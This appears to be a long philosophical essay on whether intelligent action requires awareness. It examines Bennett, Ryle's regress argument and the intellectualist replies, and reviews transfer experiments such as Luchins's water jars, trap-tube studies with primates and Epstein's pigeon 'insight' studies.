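Suppose the council removed the footbridge last night and put up no notice. Ann walks down to the canal and finds the bridge gone. Going there would no longer get her to the station, so Taylor's law without the word "registers" can't explain why she went. Her goal explains her walk only if we add that she thought the bridge was still there.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, tries to allow for error while still describing the agent from outside. An animal that usually catches flies might sometimes snap at a piece of bark blowing past. Its surroundings then contain no food, but to the animal's senses they resemble other surroundings that do contain a fly. Bennett calls these other surroundings the *comparison set*. When the animal snaps at the bark, it does what would probably have fed it in surroundings from that set. We can explain Ann's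 walk similarly, by saying that the street looked as it does on mornings when the bridge is standing.

This works well for mistakes that come from how things look. But suppose Ann's neighbour is beside her at the corner with an equally good view, and somebody has told him about the bridge. He turns right and she turns left. Their surroundings and eyesight are the same, so the comparison set can't depend only on those. It must also depend on what each of them has heard and understood, and then "relevantly similar" means something like "similar as far as she can tell". Bennett leaves room for this, because he makes similarity relative to the animal, but the more complex an agent's mistakes are, the more our description of the set resembles a description of her beliefs.

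Once we allow beliefs, we also need to stop them from explaining everything. We could say that Ann knew the bridge was gone and wanted to look at the gap. Bennett, in *Reading minds in behaviour*, thinks we need a principled way to prevent such trade-offs between beliefs and desires. He suggests connecting an animal's beliefs to its surroundings by finding out what it is sensitive to. He also suggests assuming that its desires stay fairly constant unless its condition changes, so that we can check the desires we ascribed to it against what it does later. If Ann groans at the gap and hurries off towards the road bridge, she didn't come to look at the gap. This is a sensible practical answer to Chisholm and Geach, but it tells us how to choose between ascriptions of belief and desire without defining either.

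### Does "registers" bring back the agent's point of view?

Malcolm, in *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, gives the general form of a purposive explanation as a law that whenever an organism has a goal and believes some behaviour is required to achieve it, it will behave in that way. So the law itself mentions belief. Malcolm also argues that this law, unlike the laws of neurophysiology, isn't contingent, so nobody had to discover it by experiment. Bennett agrees at least that it is "analytic", or true because of what the words mean, that an animal does what it thinks will produce what it wants.

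If so, we may be able to define registering by what it does. For Ann to register that the footbridge leads to the station is for her to be in a state that the right evidence produces and that leads her to cross the bridge when she wants to get to the station. This is a functional definition of the kind that Ramsey and Lewis made possible, and it needn't mention consciousness.

It does bring back the agent's point of view in one respect. Whether the bridge leads to the station doesn't depend on how we describe the station. Suppose the station is also the oldest building in the county, which Ann doesn't know. A route to one is a route to the other, so Taylor's original law applies equally to both. But Ann registers the bridge as leading to the station and not as leading to the oldest building in the county, and only the first explains her walk. Anscombe made the same point about the man who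 knows that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's. So Taylor and Bennett don't avoid step 3 on its undemanding reading, because Bennett had to put something like it into his law before the law could be true of any animal.

The demanding reading does not follow, since "registers" does not imply that the agent could answer the question "Why?". Bennett's rule for deciding how much to credit an agent with is useful here. A monkey that gives a warning cry may want its companions to believe that a leopard is nearby, or it may just want them up a tree. If it cries only when climbing is useful, we should say just that it wants them to climb. We need to bring in the information about the leopard only if the monkey also cries when the others ought to hide or keep still, so that the occasions have nothing in common except that each response would suit a leopard's being near. Even then,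 Bennett doubts that we could ever show that the monkey is thinking about beliefs.

By the same rule, we should credit Ann with knowing what she is doing and why only if her behaviour requires it. Looking for a bus when the trains stop doesn't require it. It does show that catching the train was a means to something else, so we have to credit her with a more distant goal. But an engineer could give the route-finding program a bus timetable and her sister's address, and it would then send her to the bus stop too. Anscombe didn't think that an agent must be able to state its aims to have them. She allowed that a cat stalking a bird can have an intention, although it can't express one.

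## Does requiring awareness bring back the regress that Ryle attacked?

If Ann has to see the footbridge as a way to the station, her seeing it can look like a second, hidden performance that accompanies her walking. Ryle argued that explanations of this sort lead to a regress. He was attacking the intellectualist legend, the view that an intelligent act requires an inner act of considering a proposition, such as a rule or a fact about what leads to what. His argument works against some kinds of awareness but not others, so those who want to keep awareness out of the analysis can't use it against all his critics at once.

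### Considering and applying

Written out in steps, the argument is this:

1. An act is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable proposition, and this considering guides the act.
2. Considering a proposition is itself an act, which people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. Stupid considering doesn't make the act it guides intelligent.
4. So the considering must be intelligent, and by step 1 another act of considering must guide it.
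5. The same goes for that act, and so on without end.

Ann can't complete an endless series before she turns a corner, so if step 1 were true she could never act intelligently. Ryle compares this to borrowing money, which would be impossible if no one had any.

Step 2 is hard to deny, since "stupid thinking" is not a contradiction. As Bengson and Moffett (2011) present the argument in *Knowing How*, Ryle only implies step 3, but he gives a good reason for it. A hero in a difficult situation might recall a cooking recipe or a rule of formal logic. He would be considering a proposition, but it would be a silly one to consider just then, and it wouldn't make his next action any cleverer.

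Ryle's second version of the regress argument grants that the agent thinks of the right proposition at the right moment. She still has to apply a general maxim to her particular situation. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical tip he can think of. The opponent can recite them all but still plays badly, because he doesn't see which tip fits the position, or sees it and can't work out how to apply it. We could give him another tip about when to use the others, but he would have to apply that one too.

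The same thing happens in reasoning. A pupil understands some premises P and a conclusion C, but doesn't see that C follows. His teacher adds propositions for him to accept:

- If P, then C.
- If P, and if P then C, then C.

A pupil agrees to every premise of an argument and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Ryle took this puzzle from Lewis Carroll. His solution is that knowing a rule of inference is knowing how to move from accepting some things to accepting others, rather than knowing one more truth to add to the premises.

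Ben has this problem with his sheet. According to one line, he should turn left if Mill Lane is blocked, and this morning a van has stopped halfway across the lane. Somebody could add that a lane counts as open if a person can squeeze past, but then Ben has to decide whether that includes squeezing past a van with its engine running. At some point he has to judge for himself or respond from habit.

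### Four things that awareness could be

"Ann is aware of what she is doing" could mean any of the following:

- *An accompanying thought.* As she turns left, Ann consciously thinks that this will take her to the footbridge.
- *Standing knowledge.* Ann knows facts about how to get to the station, whether or not she is thinking of them at the time.
- *Practical knowledge.* In Anscombe's sense, Ann knows without observing herself that she is crossing the canal in order to catch the train.
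- *The ability to explain.* If someone asked, Ann could say what she is doing and why.

The regress of considering refutes the claim that intelligent action requires one of these kinds of awareness only if the awareness is something Ann does besides walking and has to do well. The regress of applying refutes it only if the awareness leaves open how to apply what she is aware of to the particular case.

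Ryle was attacking the appeal to an accompanying thought, and both regresses work against it if the thought is supposed to make the act intelligent. The series stops if the thought needn't be an achievement and just comes into Ann's head, as thoughts often do, because then no earlier thought has to guide it. But the right maxim might also come into the stupid chess player's head by luck, and he would be no better off. If we add that the thought must come to Ann because it is relevant, and that she must grasp what it means for her next step, then this grasp makes her turn intelligent, and the thought seems optional. Ryle also thought the story was factually false. People who make or see a good joke don't first persuade themselves by an argument, and it is hard to say what the argument would be.

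Requiring the ability to explain an act does not bring back Ryle's regress. Explaining is itself an act that people do well or badly, so if every intelligent act required the ability to explain it, Ann would also need to be able to explain her explanation. She might say, for example, that she mentioned the footbridge because someone asked. The requirement implies an endless series of abilities, but she doesn't have to exercise any of them before setting off. Similarly, nobody finds it paradoxical that someone who can add is able to do endlessly many sums.

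The better objection to this requirement is that it excludes too many people. Ryle points out that a pupil may argue well without having heard of formal logic, and that a girl may be a clever cook without having considered a general truth about cooking. Giving good advice, he says, takes at least three skills that the activity itself may not require: abstracting, expressing and impressing. So a person who can't explain what she is doing may lack only one of these. She may also be able to explain some of what she does but not all of it. Ann, for example, could probably tell us why she took the footbridge but not how she kept her balance on the icy steps.

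### Can knowledge guide an act without being an act?

Most later defenders of intellectualism have chosen standing knowledge. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, philosophers had largely taken Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that for granted until Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) revived the dispute. Stanley and Williamson hold that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, and they begin with language. To know where the station is, or when the train leaves, is to know the answer to a question, and "Ann knows how to get to the station" appears to have the same form. On their view, the sentence is true if Ann knows, of some way of getting to the station, that it is a way for her to get there.

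Stanley and Williamson give the regress in a slightly different form, which Alva Noë quotes in *Against Intellectualism* (2005). Suppose that whenever we do anything we use our knowledge of how to do it, and that to use knowledge of a fact we have to contemplate a proposition. Contemplating is something we do, so it would require more knowledge of how to do things, and more contemplating. They reply that no single meaning of "do" makes both suppositions true. We digest food without knowing how to, so the first supposition is plausible only for intentional actions. But we use our knowledge all the time without intentionally contemplating it. If some contemplation happens automatically, then, like digestion, it needs no further knowledge. Noë doesn't defend Ryle's argument as it stands, but he thinks a similar regress argument succeeds.

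An example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, which Stanley uses and Small quotes, makes the reply convincing. When you leave a room, you turn the knob and push the door. You act on your knowledge that this will open it, without saying so to yourself or doing anything else with the proposition. In *Know How* (2011), Stanley therefore distinguishes the view that Ryle attacked from a "reasonable" intellectualism. On the reasonable view, knowledge of facts guides an intelligent action without the agent first calling those facts to mind, and automatic mechanisms apply the knowledge to the situation.

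Bengson and Moffett generalise this. They suppose that some state of Ann's produces intelligent action when it is triggered or applied. A mechanism in her may trigger it, or she may apply it herself, but either way the triggering or applying isn't a further thing that she does intelligently. The requirement in step 1 therefore doesn't apply to it, and the series ends after one member. They add that Ryle's own account has the same structure. He says that an intelligent act exercises a trained disposition, and he doesn't require another intelligent act to trigger that disposition. If he did, he would have a regress too, as Parry suggested in 1980.

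This seems to be a complete answer to the regress of considering. A state isn't an act, and although people can do sums cleverly or stupidly, they can't know the way to the station cleverly or stupidly in the same sense. But it doesn't yet deal with the chess player who has standing knowledge of all the maxims and still plays badly. Bengson and Moffett therefore look for a special way of having knowledge. Stanley and Williamson speak of a "practical mode of presentation", which means, roughly, thinking of a way of acting as something to do and not just as something to describe. Bengson and Moffett themselves suggest that a person who knows how to do something *understands* a way of doing it, which requires a reasonable mastery of the concepts involved. They also mention the Oxford philosopher H. H. Price, who in 1946 described a pilot who is asked by a passenger what a stall is and responds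 by pulling back the stick and doing one. Price took this to show how familiarity with a kind of thing can turn directly into action.

Each proposal has to avoid relying on the kind of disposition Ryle used to explain intelligence. If the chess player lacks the practical mode of presentation *because* he can't use the maxims, then having it may just be being able to use them, and the intellectualist has described a disposition under another name. Bengson and Moffett call avoiding this problem one of the most pressing tasks for intellectualists. The appeal to understanding avoids it but raises another, because critics and defenders of a dispositional analysis disagree about understanding itself.

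### Must a state of knowledge still be applied?

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, Tanney answers the defence by arguing that moving from acts to states only hides the difficulty. If a state helps because its owner has "latched onto" a proposition, or entertains it in the practical way, we can ask whether she has latched onto it properly. If the state then becomes active, we can ask whether it does so appropriately. The regress returns if something intelligent ensures this. A mechanism would stop the regress, but Tanney thinks it would leave the success we wanted to explain a mystery. She also doubts that the subject would still be thinking, because thinking, as Ryle said, is something we do well or badly, not something that goes on in us like digestion.

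Small makes a similar objection easier to assess by separating how well an intelligent agent chooses a means from how well she carries it out. Suppose a woman knows that she could open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door near the lock, pressing a button on the wall or ordering a subordinate to open it. Her knowledge that each would work doesn't explain why she sensibly chose the knob. And after choosing it, she could still twist it so hard that it came off in her hand.

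A defender of standing knowledge could describe what the agent knows in more detail. Perhaps she knows that turning the knob gently with her right hand is a way to open the door. Small replies that this only shifts what needs explaining. The more precisely we describe each way of acting, the more ways she knows, and the more we have to explain about her choice of this one. If we describe the ways loosely, we have more to explain about how she carries one out. Ellen Fridland reaches the same conclusion about Stanley's automatic mechanisms in *Problems with Intellectualism* (2012). She argues that however finely we divide up the propositions, mechanisms that end the regress can't also give the intellectualist an adequate account of skilled action.

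Small's other complaint is that what a mechanism does may not be something the agent does. Harry Frankfurt gave the example of pupils that widen as the light fades. A mechanism guides this movement for a purpose, but the person doesn't widen his pupils. If a similar mechanism selects and controls Ann's movements, why should she get the credit? This is a fair question, but it doesn't show that she deserves none. A process can be intelligent as a whole even if no single step is. Small would need to say what distinguishes a mechanism that is part of someone's skill from one that merely operates inside her, and he remarks that nobody has really explained the metaphor of guidance.

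Stanley also argues that even if knowing how were a set of dispositions, some automatic mechanism would have to activate the right one. Defending Ryle, Small replies that such mechanisms belong to physiology and have no place in a philosophical account of intelligent action. But an intellectualist could say much the same about the mechanisms that apply knowledge of facts. The two sides are more evenly matched here than either admits, because both need some exercise of intelligence that no earlier one guides.

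Tanney and Small have shown that standing knowledge can't be the whole explanation of why an act is intelligent, but they haven't brought back the regress against it. A critic of the dispositional analysis may accept that standing knowledge isn't the whole explanation, since he claims only that the analysis must *mention* awareness. But he should be troubled by how much standing knowledge Ben has. Ben knows that turning left at the cones is a way for him to get to the station, and he knows a trillion other facts of this kind. Standing knowledge distinguishes him from Ann only if it has to include how each step helps, and Ben can't tell us that.

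Some of the dispute is about the phrase "knows how" more than about intelligence. Critics of Ryle cite a ski instructor who knows how to do jumps that he can't perform, and a master chef who still knows how to cook after losing his arms. These are good cases against the view that knowing how to do something is the same as being able to do it. Small argues that Ryle never held this view, and that he used "knowing how" for whatever explains the intelligence of intelligent action. Tanney's dog Rasteau has learned to sit on command. We can say that he knows how to sit when told to, or that he knows that he should sit when told to, and Tanney thinks that in that setting the two mean the same thing. If so, we can't learn much about the mind by asking which phrase is more basic.

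### Knowing it in doing it

Anscombe's account of practical knowledge largely avoids the regress. Ann's knowledge that she is crossing the canal to catch the train is not a separate act, so it makes no sense to ask whether she does it well. It is already knowledge of what she is doing here, so she doesn't have to apply a general maxim to this canal. If she stops to work out a route, that is another intelligent act, and she knows she is doing it, but this knowledge is not a further act either. Her answers to the question "Why?" do form a series, but it runs from turning left to crossing the canal to catching the train, and ends at something she wants. Ryle's regress is instead a series of earlier acts that she would have to complete before she could turn left.

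Ryle complained that Aristotle's account of practical reasoning is circular, because the agent would have to do the reasoning intelligently. This is a good objection if Aristotle meant that people argue with themselves before they act, but Anscombe denied that he did. She wasn't trying to explain how an unintelligent movement becomes an intelligent one, and her account can't give the intellectualist the explanation of this that he wanted. If Ann's knowledge is an aspect of her crossing the canal, it can't also be a separate ingredient that made the crossing intelligent.

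Ryle describes an intelligent agent as "thinking what he is doing", and his account of this is surprisingly close to Anscombe's. He discusses a tennis player who is attending to the game, applying what he has learned to shots he hasn't met before, and constantly judging or misjudging them. If thinking means sitting back and reflecting, the player would have to stop the game to do it. In a broader sense he is thinking throughout, and using his wits and playing are, in words that Bäckström and Gustafsson quote, "one single occupation, not two rival occupations". This kind of thinking is different from watching yourself. Ryle says he can run upstairs two steps at a time from force of habit and notice that he is doing so, and the running remains automatic. Small adds that Ryle took the knowledge involved in skilled action to rest on neither observation nor inference.

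Bäckström and Gustafsson argue that Stanley misses all this because he misquotes a crucial sentence. Ryle writes that people ordinarily express "this point" by calling an action intelligent if and only if the agent is thinking what he is doing. Stanley's quotation replaces "this point" with "[The intellectualist point]", so that Ryle seems to be describing the view he is attacking. But "this point" refers back to the previous paragraph, about the clock and the seal, in which Ryle gives his own view.

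Bäckström and Gustafsson are right about the sentence. A couple of pages after giving the regress, Ryle equates doing something intelligently with doing it "thinking what I am doing", and says that this is doing one thing and not two. He could hardly have written this if he thought the regress had refuted the idea. Stanley's mistake is somewhat understandable, since Ryle immediately adds that champions of the legend appeal to this same idiom. Bäckström and Gustafsson also consider the defence that the mistake doesn't affect Stanley's main argument, because knowledge can guide an action without a prior act of avowing it. That argument still answers the regress of considering, but it is wrong to picture Ryle as someone who thought that intelligent action is *uninformed*. He allowed that all but the simplest knacks involve knowing some facts, and he would not have disagreed with Ginet about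 the door.

Ryle therefore requires a kind of awareness himself, so he can't take the regress to rule out every kind. He still disagrees with Stanley, and with anyone else who thinks that movements get their intelligence from a separate state that guides them. He disagrees much less with Anscombe. As Small observes, Ryle's account is mostly negative. He says that thinking what one is doing isn't a second act and doesn't come from watching oneself, whereas Anscombe tries to say what it is.

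Ryle's positive remarks are not enough. He asks what distinguishes a soldier obediently fixing his bayonet from a bird migrating, and answers that the soldier has learned some lessons and not forgotten them. The same is true of Ben. Ryle would object that Ben's lessons were drill, but Small sees a difficulty even when the lessons weren't drill, because the fact that someone used her reason in acquiring a skill doesn't show that she is using it now. Small suggests that a person exercising a skill knows that she is exercising it, and that this knowledge is part of exercising it, though he admits that the idea needs working out. If he is right, an account of skill has to mention the agent's knowledge of what she is doing, and a strict dispositional analysis can't accept that unless the knowledge turns out to be a further set of readinesses.

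It is also unclear how much of this awareness an intelligent agent needs at any one moment. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting automatically*, argues that Ryle's contrast between skill and habit conflates two uses of "automatically". We can use the word to explain how a person succeeds without paying attention, as when Ann chats to her neighbour all the way to the footbridge, or to explain why a performance goes wrong, as when she sets off for the station on a morning when she meant to go to the dentist. Ryle's contrast is convincing in the second case but much less so in the first, where Ann seems to be using her knowledge of the town perfectly well. A defender of the dispositional analysis can treat her like the mountaineer and say that she is still thinking what she is doing if she would stop talking when she found the footbridge shut, but a critic will again ask why she would stop.

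## Can experiments tell a learned routine from understanding?

On an ordinary morning, Ann would make the same turns whether she understood her route or was repeating it, so watching her cross an open footbridge can't tell us why she would stop at a closed one. To tell understanding from repetition, psychologists let a person or an animal learn to succeed in one situation, then change the situation so that the old response fails or is no longer the best one. They call success in the new situation *transfer*. Ryle had the same idea when he asked how the marksman would shoot in a stronger wind, but an experimenter also has to decide which changes to make, and some reveal much more than others.

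### Luchins's water jars

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins published a set of puzzles about measuring water. You have three jars and as much water as you like. Suppose jar A holds 15 units, B holds 39 and C holds 3, and you need 18 units. You can fill B, then pour from it to fill A once and C twice:

B − A − 2C = 39 − 15 − 6 = 18.

Or you can just fill A and C, since 15 + 3 = 18.

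Luchins first gave one group a series of problems that the long formula could solve. When later problems also had a short solution, most of the group kept using the long one, while virtually everyone in an untrained control group used the short one, according to *Einstellung effect*. (*Einstellung* roughly means "mental set".) Another problem had jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25. The long formula gives 42, but A − C gives 25. By the usual account, 64 per cent of the trained group failed this problem, compared with 5 per cent of the controls.

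The trained group could obviously take 3 from 28. When Luchins warned people "Don't be blind", more than half of them found the short solution, so they already had the ability but weren't using it. Luchins thought habits were often useful, but in a passage that Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022) reproduces, he called mechanised thinking dangerous when "the habit masters the individual". A failure like the trained group's shows that a routine controlled what someone did on that occasion, but not that the routine was all they had.

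The strength of the effect also depends on things that have little to do with what people understand. Crooks and McNeil gave people between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that flexibility fell linearly with practice, although Luchins had reported that extra practice made no difference. Abraham and Edith Luchins tried giving people actual jars and liquid in 1950, without much success. *Einstellung defused* later compared people working at a sink with others who had no jars, and found that handling the jars weakened the mental set.

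The puzzles are also limited as a test of understanding because someone who overlooks the quicker method on the first problem may still be able to explain exactly why the long formula leaves 18 units in jar B.

### The tilted parallelogram

Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology who worked with Luchins in New York, described a more searching test in his book *Productive Thinking* (1945). He visited a class that had learned to find the area of a parallelogram. The pupils drew perpendicular lines from the two upper corners to the base line and multiplied the base by the height, and they could do this for parallelograms of various sizes and angles. Wertheimer then drew one in an unfamiliar position. Some pupils objected that they hadn't covered that yet, and others drew the usual lines from the upper corners but didn't know what to do next.

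The method works because you can cut a triangle off one end of the parallelogram and fit it onto the other end, which turns the figure into a rectangle with the same base b and height h. So

area = b × h.

This reason doesn't depend on which way up the figure is. A pupil who knows it can treat any side as the base, but one who has only learned to drop lines from the upper corners needs the figure to lie as it did in the lesson. Wertheimer therefore changed the figure's orientation, which matters to the routine but not to the reason. The teacher's new examples changed the lengths and angles but not the orientation, so no number of them could have separated the two kinds of pupil.

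An experimenter can also do the reverse and change something that matters to the reason but not to the routine. If a figure looks rather like a parallelogram but the piece you cut off one end won't fit the other, a pupil who understands the method will refuse to apply it. Wertheimer used figures of this sort. He also described a five-year-old who could find the area of a rectangle but had never learned the rule for parallelograms. She said the slanting ends were no good, asked for scissors, cut one end off and fitted it to the other.

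These are classroom observations, and we shouldn't put too much weight on the pupils' failure. A child who says "we haven't had that yet" may be thinking about what the teacher is allowed to ask. But Wertheimer's way of choosing the test is better than simply making the new problem look different.

### Capuchins and the trap tube

Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli applied a similar idea to monkeys in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys* (1994). A transparent tube lies flat, with a small trap under a hole in its middle and food to one side of the hole. The monkey can push a stick into either end of the tube. Pushing from one end moves the food out of the tube, and pushing from the other moves it into the trap.

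Four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube had 140 trials each with a tube that had a hole in it. Three never did better than chance. The fourth, Rb, got 95 per cent right over its last 60 trials. Further tests showed that Rb relied on distance, putting the stick into the end farther from the food, so its high score did not show that it had learned what the hole does.

Suppose the tube is 10 units long, with the trap at 5 and the food at 4. Rb pushes from the end farther from the food, which is the right, and the food comes out on the left, away from the trap. This rule always works when the trap is in the middle. But if the experimenter moves the trap to 3, a monkey following the rule will still push from the right, and the food will fall into the trap. Rb succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials with this arrangement. A confused monkey would have got about half of them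 right, so a score this far below chance is good evidence that Rb was following the rule.

Researchers have also turned the tube over, so that the trap is on top and can't catch anything, expecting an animal that understands the trap to stop avoiding it. James Reaux and Daniel Povinelli tested a chimpanzee called Megan, who had learned to solve the original task. With the trap upside down, she still used the end farther from the food in 39 of 40 trials, and they concluded that she didn't understand how the trap worked.

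In 2005, psychologists at the University of Redlands in California tried this on ten students. Whenever the trap was working and the sweet inside could be saved, every student saved it. When the trap was upside down and the sweet was nearer one end, they pushed from the far end in 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. They did the same in 16 of 20 trials with tubes that had no trap, so they were presumably just pushing the sweet the shorter way out. When the sweet was in the middle of a tube with a harmless trap, they used each end equally often.

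In a separate experiment, the Redlands psychologists showed nineteen students diagrams of a table with two rakes, either of which would bring in the food. One side of the table had a hole where it could do no harm. In each of two arrangements, about 80 per cent of the students chose the rake on the side without the hole, and nearly all of those who did explained that this made losing the food less likely. They avoided the harmless hole because they understood that food can fall into holes.

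This seems to me to rule out the inverted trap as a test of understanding, at least when the animal loses nothing by avoiding the trap. The test assumes that an animal that understands will have no preference, but an animal could have one for many reasons other than a failure to understand. The Redlands psychologists mention a cat in their laboratory that learned to avoid a working hole after about ten trials and then ignored the hole when it was harmless. By the original reasoning, this cat understood holes better than most chimpanzees, which they found hard to believe. Moving the trap along the tube is a better test, because an animal following the distance rule would then choose the opposite end from one that understands the trap.

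### Why apes fail and sometimes succeed

Failures are hard to interpret for other reasons too. Mulcahy and Call, in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, suggested that primates may fail because they find it particularly difficult to push food away from themselves. They gave ten great apes a modified tube, and the apes did not keep avoiding the trap when it was harmless. Past success can also hinder animals, as it hindered Luchins's participants. *Object permanence in rooks (Corvus frugilegus)* reports that rooks with experience of the original trap tube did worse on modified tubes than rooks without it, perhaps because the experienced rooks couldn't abandon a rule they had learned.

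Still, transfer between tasks has been fairly consistently limited. In *Tubes, tables and traps*, Martin-Ordas, Call and Colmenares gave great apes the same problem in two forms, one using a tube and the other a table. The apes solved both but showed no sign of applying what they had learned from one to the other. Horner and Whiten (2007) found that two of six chimpanzees developed a successful strategy with a trap tube, but found no evidence that they understood how the trap worked. Children of three and four had a similar limitation and tended to copy a demonstrator's actions whether or not those actions helped, while children of five and six mastered the task.

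Two chimpanzees in a 1995 study by Limongelli and colleagues did well even after the experimenters had moved the trap. One made a single mistake, on its first attempt, and the other made three in 30 trials. The probability of making no more than three mistakes in 30 by guessing is

(1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060) / 2^30 ≈ 1 in 240,000,

so the second chimpanzee wasn't guessing. Nor was it still following the distance rule. But it may have followed the distance rule while it worked, and then learned a new rule from its early mistakes. Each trial of a transfer test is also a lesson, so an animal's first response counts for more than its average.

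### What does a pass rule out?

A pass rules out guessing and any routine that would have failed the test. It doesn't rule out a wider routine that would have passed. Suppose a chimpanzee has learned to push food away from holes:

| Test | Use the far end | Push food away from the hole | Understand the trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trap in the middle | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Trap moved, food between it and the middle | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
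| Trap upside down | Always uses the far end | Always pushes away from the hole | May use either end |

The second test can detect a chimpanzee that uses the distance rule but not one that uses the rule about holes. We could replace the hole with a solid plug that blocks the tube, since the rule about holes doesn't cover plugs. If the chimpanzee still succeeds, a sceptic can say that it has learned to push food away from any irregularity in the tube. Any finite set of successes will fit some rule, because a sceptic who finds no simpler one can list each situation with its response, as Ben's sheet does.

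But a routine needs a source. Somebody wrote Ben's sheet for him. An experimenter knows what the animal has had a chance to learn in the laboratory, so if nothing in its training could have taught it to avoid plugs, the sceptic has to find another source, perhaps evolution. *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children* (2011) points out that if natural selection had prepared animals to attend to the perceptual features that usually matter, behaviour based on those features could come very close to behaviour based on physical knowledge. Povinelli is more pessimistic in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?* (2020). Looking back on twenty years of work since his own experiments, he concludes that psychologists who test animals for higher-order thinking face conceptual problems that they have mostly failed to acknowledge. Part of the difficulty is that such thinking depends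 on ordinary perception of objects and events, so whenever an animal has something to reason about, it also has something to respond to directly.

Povinelli is right that success on a single test can't show whether an animal understands the task or has learned a routine, but this doesn't mean a sceptic can always explain success as a routine. If he specifies the routine in advance, we can design a test that it would fail, which is how Visalberghi and Limongelli showed that Rb was following one. If he only widens the routine after each success, he isn't predicting anything. And if he widens it to "whatever would lose the food, do something that avoids it", he is no longer describing a fixed response to one kind of situation, and Bennett would count his account as an explanation by a goal.

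Experimenters can also learn from wasted effort. *Fairly flexible*, a 2025 study of capuchins and squirrel monkeys, used an apparatus in which rods held up a reward. On their first trial, 21 of 23 monkeys got the reward, but only six, all capuchins, removed just the rods beneath it. Across all trials, the capuchins were this efficient about 70 per cent of the time and the squirrel monkeys about 13 per cent. Apes in an earlier experiment were this efficient about 91 per cent of the time. An observer who recorded only whether the monkeys got the food would have missed most of these differences.

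### Epstein's pigeons

An experiment with pigeons is the most difficult case for anyone who thinks they can recognise understanding when they see it. In 1917 the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler had described a chimpanzee that couldn't reach a hanging banana, paced about for several minutes, then suddenly moved a box near it, climbed up and tore the banana down. Köhler attributed such solutions to insight because they came suddenly and in one continuous sequence, not by trial and error.

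Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, taught pigeons the parts of this solution separately. A bird learned to push a cardboard box towards a green spot placed at various points along the wall. At other times it learned to climb onto a fixed box and peck a small toy banana overhead. It also learned that jumping and flying at the banana were useless. The banana was never there when the bird was learning to push.

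For the test, the experimenters hung the banana out of reach, put the box elsewhere and omitted the green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then each bird rather suddenly began pushing the box towards the banana, correcting its direction, until it stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, but the lights were bright for filming, and it succeeded within four minutes of the experimenters dimming them.

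The other seven birds had different training:

- Two had learned to peck the banana but not to climb. They stretched towards it and gave up.
- Two had learned to climb and peck but not to push. Neither pushed the box.
- Two had learned to climb, peck and push, but not to push *towards* anything. They pushed the box all over the floor, and one happened to stop in a suitable place after more than 14 minutes.
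- One had the full training except that nobody had discouraged it from jumping and flying. It wasted several minutes on that, and solved the problem after about seven.

These controls show that the birds needed both skills, and that their pushing had to be directed. They don't show that the successful birds had only separate skills. Ann, too, couldn't get to the station if she had never learned any of the streets, so depending on earlier lessons doesn't show a lack of understanding.

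Epstein and colleagues, however, explain the performance without mentioning insight. At first the banana and the box prompt competing responses, which makes the bird look puzzled. Its interest in the banana fades because stretching achieves nothing, and it turns to the box and starts to push. Pushing eventually puts the box under the banana, and the bird has learned to climb and peck when it sees the box there. They call this *automatic chaining*. Each response changes the surroundings in a way that sets off the next, so the responses can form a sensible whole even if nothing inside the bird connects them. *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987) reports a longer sequence from one bird, which also had to open a door to get at the box.

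The hardest step to explain is the one where the bird pushes the box *towards the banana*, since it had only learned to push towards a spot. Epstein and colleagues admitted that the reason was unclear. They found that birds which had learned to push towards the spot but had never pecked the banana didn't push towards it, but did once they had learned to peck it. This suggests that the banana had become something the bird was trying to get. But the bird might also have come to associate both the spot and the banana with food, and so treated one like the other.

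A 1991 replication by Carmen Luciano helps to decide between these explanations. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues, 2026) reports that she taught two pigeons to push the box *away* from the spot. In the final test, one pushed the box away from the banana, and the other didn't push at all. A bird that treated the banana like the spot would push the box away from it, but a bird that saw the box as something to climb on would have no reason to. This is only one bird, but its mistake is as informative as Rb's.

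Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, set out to test directly whether the birds saw the box as a means of reaching the banana. They first repeated Epstein's experiment with two pigeons. One spent its entire first test, which lasted 20 minutes, pushing the box around, often near the banana, without climbing onto it. After more training, in which pushing was rewarded only when the target spot was present, it solved the problem in 128 seconds. The other bird took 166 seconds.

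The experimenters then gave pigeons a choice of two blue boxes. The birds had learned to push both, but one had a flat top, while the other had a funnel and blunt metal points that made it almost impossible to stand on. A bird that wanted something to stand on should have ignored the box with the points. One of the pigeons that had solved the original problem pushed both boxes and never reached the banana in two attempts. Another pigeon reached it in all three attempts, after 214, 262 and 57 seconds, but it also pushed the useless box, and in the second attempt it moved that box farther than the good one. With only the good box present, it needed 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learned to push only one of them when the experimenters rewarded this.

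The birds had climbed only on boxes of other colours, never on the flat blue one, and Cook and Fowler agree that practice on it would probably have helped. Perhaps the birds wanted a box under the banana but couldn't judge which box would do. Even then, their understanding of why the box was useful would have a serious gap. So the pigeons probably had the banana as a goal, in Bennett's undemanding sense, without seeing pushing the box as a way to stand on it. On this evidence, separately learned routines can produce a sudden, correct solution to a new problem, so Köhler's signs of insight aren't enough to establish that an animal understands what it is doing.

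Rodrigues and colleagues have since moved the problem to a touchscreen, where pigeons steer a Pacman figure by pecking. The birds learned to go round barriers to reach a banana and, separately, to use portals to reach a green dot. They then faced puzzles that combined these skills. Only three of the eight birds reached the tests, and some of them showed evidence of combining what they had learned. The computer records every peck, which is an improvement on judging from film whether a pigeon looks perplexed.

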